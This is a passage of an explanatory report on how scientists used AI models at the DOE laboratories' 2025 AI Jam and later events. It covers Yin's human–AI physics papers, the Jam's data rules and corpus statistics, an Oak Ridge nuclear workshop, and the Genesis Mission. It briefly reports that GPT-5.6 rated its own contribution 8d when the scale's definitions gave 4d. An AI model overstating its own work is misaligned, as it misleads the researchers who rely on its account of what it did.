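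| 5d, co-led | Conceives the project independently, as the human also does | Decorated Potts magnets |
| 6d, reshaped | Helps turn the research in a new direction | Heisenberg magnets, with Tsvelik |
| 7d, bootstrapped | Solves a key example that the human then generalises | Potts chain |
| 8d, driven | Generalises from the human's examples | None |
| 9d, led | Conceives and completes the work, which the human checks | Two episodes in the September 2026 paper |

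Yin reports that the AI itself assigned the 2d, 6d and 7d ratings to the earlier studies. A rating depends heavily on what the human already knew. For the decorated Potts paper, o3-mini-high read Yin's two earlier manuscripts, suggested five research directions and carried out the first in a few minutes, although Yin had to remind it of a step that simplified the matrix. He had already derived all the equations but had not shown them to the model. By his account, the same work would have been rated 2d if he had written it up first, and 8d if he had not known how to do it.

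Yin suggests that 7d may be an early sign of artificial superintelligence. The Potts chain is weak support for that, because the model needed correcting on the three-colour case and failed on the general case.

By September 2026 Yin was working with OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6. *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026) extends the Potts solution from very long chains to chains of any length with open ends. Yin numbers the colours, takes the difference between each pair of neighbours, and reverses the sign of every other difference, wrapping round at q. Each arrangement of the original chain then corresponds to an arrangement of the simpler chain in a field that has exactly the same energy.

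The paper also proves a similar result for spins that can point in any direction, which two physicists argued in 1990 could not be derived this way. GPT-5.6 proposed extending the work to a much wider range of interactions and constructed the proof. Yin then noticed that the proof still held if the interactions varied along the chain. He rated two of the model's contributions 9d. The rating for the proof is generous, because he had already suggested in his prompt that the result held in any number of dimensions.

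Yin published a 154-page transcript of the conversation, with the model's errors left in. At one point the model rated its own contribution 8d, although it was 4d by the scale's definitions. Yin acknowledges that a single case cannot show how often such discoveries happen, and proposes replaying the work with fresh copies of the model to see whether earlier or later human intervention changes the outcome.

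Other physicists had also obtained new results with AI by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. In the Potts work a year earlier, Yin, rather than the AI, had produced the general proof.

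## What was done with the data and what followed

The organisers also wanted a record of the day for the laboratories and companies to study afterwards. The terms for the record were called the Rules of Engagement and appeared on Argonne National Laboratory's application page.

### How a record reached the corpus

Participants had to save their own records as text that both people and software could review. *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills* (Cappello, Getty and colleagues, 2026) lists the main parts of a record: a description of the problem, the prompts, any attachments, the model, its responses and an assessment of them. Participants could use other AI models for comparison but were supposed to include and label those models' full output.

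Before handing over a record, participants could remove anything they had entered by mistake, such as sensitive information or details that identified them. The rules let them decide what to share but encouraged them to share as much as possible. In the call for participation, however, Argonne National Laboratory expected all attendees to share the models' outputs for evaluation and training.

The laboratories would then pool the records from all nine sites, and laboratory leaders would check them for sensitive or inappropriate material. They had to consider combinations of records as well as single ones. A question about a detector or an unusual metal may be harmless on its own, but a dozen such questions from one weapons laboratory could suggest what it is working on.

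Participants, laboratories and companies would all receive this version. Each company would then review the sessions that used its models and flag items to remove or redact. The rules did not limit the grounds for flagging, so a company could in principle have flagged an answer for being embarrassing. Neither company appears to have said what it flagged, if anything. The version left after this last review was the "final approved corpus".

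### Who may use it and what they may publish

The laboratories and the companies may use the final corpus for research and to evaluate, develop and train models. The laboratories may add to it and share it with people and companies that join later sessions, but nobody else may have it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have said whether they trained any model on it.

Any publication drawn from the corpus must credit the Jam, and the laboratories and companies must review it first. The review requirement was apparently to last for a set number of months, which the organisers had not yet chosen. External publications may not connect results with a particular model unless all the participating companies agree, case by case. Anthropic could therefore stop a paper from naming OpenAI's o3-mini, even if the paper had nothing to do with Claude.

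These restrictions apply to studies of the corpus but not to participants' accounts of their own work, so Yin's papers could name o3-mini-high, and Plata and Yazak could name the models that Brookhaven's scientists used. Most of what the public knows about how particular models performed that day comes from such accounts.

### What Argonne has shown of the corpus

In slides for a September 2025 talk, Cappello and colleagues reported more than 2,800 problems, 720 of them from Argonne, and more than 15,000 assessed responses. OpenAI had counted more than 4,000 questions and 20,000 prompts. Nobody has explained the difference, but OpenAI may have counted everything participants sent, while Argonne could count only what participants chose to share and what remained after the reviews.

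The talk also included a count of the models used, grouped here by company where the label is clear:

| Model | Count |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2,139 |
| o3-mini-high | 1,390 |
| o1 pro | 1,189 |
| Other OpenAI models | 797 |
| Claude models | 370 |
| Other or unclear | 443 |

The total, 6,328, matches neither the number of problems nor the number of responses, and the slide does not define the unit being counted. OpenAI's models account for about 87% of the count and Anthropic's for about 6%, so the Jam was mostly a trial of OpenAI's models.

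The same slides contain what seem to be the only public scores from the February session. A language model graded the responses from 1 to 5 on a range of skills, and the average across the corpus was about 2.8. In a second analysis, it graded them from 1 to 10 using written criteria, such as whether the response distinguished correlation from causation, and the average was about 8.1.

The first figure is slightly below the midpoint of its scale, while the second is far above the midpoint of its own. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 as the judge made little difference to the first result, so the scale and grading instructions probably matter more than which of the two models was the judge. Both judges were OpenAI models grading mostly OpenAI's output. Because the results from the same corpus differ so much, the scores don't show whether the answers were mediocre or good.

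The slides do not break down the scores by model. The rules would forbid such a breakdown, but the slides do not give them as the reason. The participants' own assessments would be more useful than an AI judge's, but neither the talk nor the 2026 tutorial appears to summarise them. The tutorial, sixteen months after the Jam, repeated the same totals and the average of 2.8. Cappello and colleagues wrote in the 2025 talk that such experiments were "just nascent" and that they needed to understand better what to record.

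### Who benefits from the rules

The companies obtained hard problems from working scientists, along with the scientists' judgements of the answers. Such material is expensive. According to the slides by Cappello and colleagues, question writers for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, earned $95 to $150 an hour. At those rates, hiring 1,500 people for the five and a half hours on Berkeley's timetable would cost roughly $800,000 to $1.2 million. Many of the problems also came from unfinished research, so their answers were less likely to be in the models' training data.

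In return, the laboratories got access to the newest models, help from company staff and some influence over later versions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the partnership as a chance to improve American models and then deploy them widely at laboratories and universities. Cappello and colleagues wrote in the tutorial that the corpus would help the companies improve their models, and that better models would improve the laboratories' research.

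Outside researchers cannot look up the prompts behind a reported success, check whether the answer was right, or test whether a different judge would score the corpus differently. A laboratory choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic could use the corpus to compare them, but a hospital or a foreign institute could not, even though a public agency's laboratories gathered the data.

There are good reasons for some of this. Some of the hosts do sensitive work, and even careful participants make mistakes. Scientists might also have brought duller problems if they had expected strangers to read their unpublished ideas. A public ranking based on one day's use by volunteers would have been risky for the companies. It would also have been a poor ranking, because participants brought different problems and used Claude far less often than o3-mini.

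The security argument justifies checking the records and perhaps keeping most of them private. It is a weaker justification for the companies' veto over naming models, which would apply to careful comparisons as well as careless ones. Cappello and colleagues had already named o1-preview and described its weaknesses in Argonne's published analysis of its pilot session. But that session involved only one company's model, and two competitors may have been harder to persuade. The laboratories could still release a small, checked sample of problems and answers if the companies agreed to change the rules.

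### The promised report and the promised series

On the day of the Jam, OpenAI promised a follow-up report on how scientists could use AI models. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory repeated the promise on 18 March 2025. As of December 2026, no such report appears to be public. Argonne's slides, the closest substitute, contain totals, averages and example topics but no detailed findings.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) covers a similar subject but uses different evidence and does not mention the Jam. It draws on a sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2025 and reports that nearly 1.3 million people a week discussed advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT. It also profiles individual researchers, two of whom had since joined OpenAI.

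The rules may have made the promised report harder to produce, because they required the laboratories and both companies to review anything drawn from the corpus. But they still allowed a report that left out the models' names, and the organisers do not appear to have explained why none was published.

There is also no public sign of a second AI Jam. Argonne had called the February event the first of several with different AI companies, and Los Alamos National Laboratory described it that April as the first in a nationwide DOE initiative. Nancy Washton of Pacific Northwest was sure there would "be a next time" and hoped for ten times the turnout.

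Laboratories held similar events with other companies under other names. CleanTechnica's *NREL & Google Host Artificial Intelligence Hackathon* (2025) describes a two-day event at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which had not hosted the Jam. Participants used Google's Gemini for code, research and maps while working on the energy problems of data centres. Argonne sent staff, but the article does not present the hackathon as part of the Jam series.

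### Oak Ridge's nuclear energy workshop

The event most similar in format to the Jam took place at Oak Ridge on 1 May 2025, two months later. Fourteen teams, six working on fusion and eight on fission, spent one day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other tools on nuclear energy problems. Prasanna Balaprakash, the contact for the workshop, had taken part in the Jam's video discussion. The paper on the workshop, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025), does not mention the Jam in its introduction or summary, so the evidence for a connection is the similar format and the people involved.

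The teams got the most help with the early stages of research. One team wanted to plan an AI model that could simulate and control a fusion reactor. Its members gave ChatGPT-4.5 their notes and described their areas of expertise, and it divided the project into tasks. Each person worked on one part for two or three hours, and by the end they had a concept paper. Another team asked which medical isotopes Oak Ridge's research reactor could make and got a correct answer assembled from scattered sources.

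The models did much worse on details. No team produced code ready for real use. Several could not get working input files for MCNP and SCALE, programs that simulate radiation and reactors, despite extensive prompting. The models had little access to restricted software, and they missed important studies behind paywalls. One team got a ranking of five candidate materials for a fusion reactor but no truly new alloy. Others found incorrect parameter values and citations.

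Some of the successes were plans that nobody had yet carried out, such as a complete experimental programme with a budget but few technical details. The fusion team had not trained its model either, and training would have taken tens of thousands of node-hours on a supercomputer. Another team had a more concrete success, using sound and strain measurements to predict how materials degrade. Its predictions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data, although the Python code was unreliable and the method still needed extensive validation.

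The teams judged their own work, so the findings are no more rigorous than the interviews from the Jam. But they are much easier to examine because Almeldein and colleagues name the people and tools behind each project and describe what failed. Their report is dated 2 September 2025, four months after the workshop. A one-day session could evidently lead to a detailed public report, at least when the session was small and involved one laboratory.

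### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Its leader, DOE under secretary for science Darío Gil, has had to answer reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 December 2025 to support the mission and other DOE work. It sets a framework for sharing information and expertise, with fusion as one possible subject, and leaves specific projects to later agreements. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says the memorandum builds on earlier work with the laboratories and gives the Jam as the first example of that work, ahead of the Venado agreement.

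In July 2026 eight DOE laboratories and sites held a joint clinic on AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a series of steps. Five of the eight had hosted the Jam. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026), the day began with shared talks and a panel that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the afternoon, people at each site worked on their own problems or on a common one. The account mentions the Genesis Mission but not the Jam.

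The clinic was mainly for training, and many participants were students. Its shared problem had a known answer, which the Jam lacked. Participants built tools to find bent, broken or missing struts in X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, and could compare the results with the true structure. The agents could inspect files and run code themselves.

Twelve days after the clinic, OpenAI announced $4 million of access to its coding agent, Codex, for about 2,000 Genesis researchers. It also promised $3 million towards two large research campaigns, one on superconductors and one on where AI can already advance science using existing knowledge and data. The second addresses a question close to the one the laboratories had hoped the Jam would help answer. As it had in December, OpenAI cites the Jam as groundwork in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), and mentions the number of scientists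 and their "structured feedback" but no findings.

Much larger commitments followed in October, when the White House announced that 11 companies would provide $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium of public and private partners. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) does not connect these commitments with the Jam. The real value of the tools and credits depends partly on how the companies price their products and on how much of the allowance researchers use.
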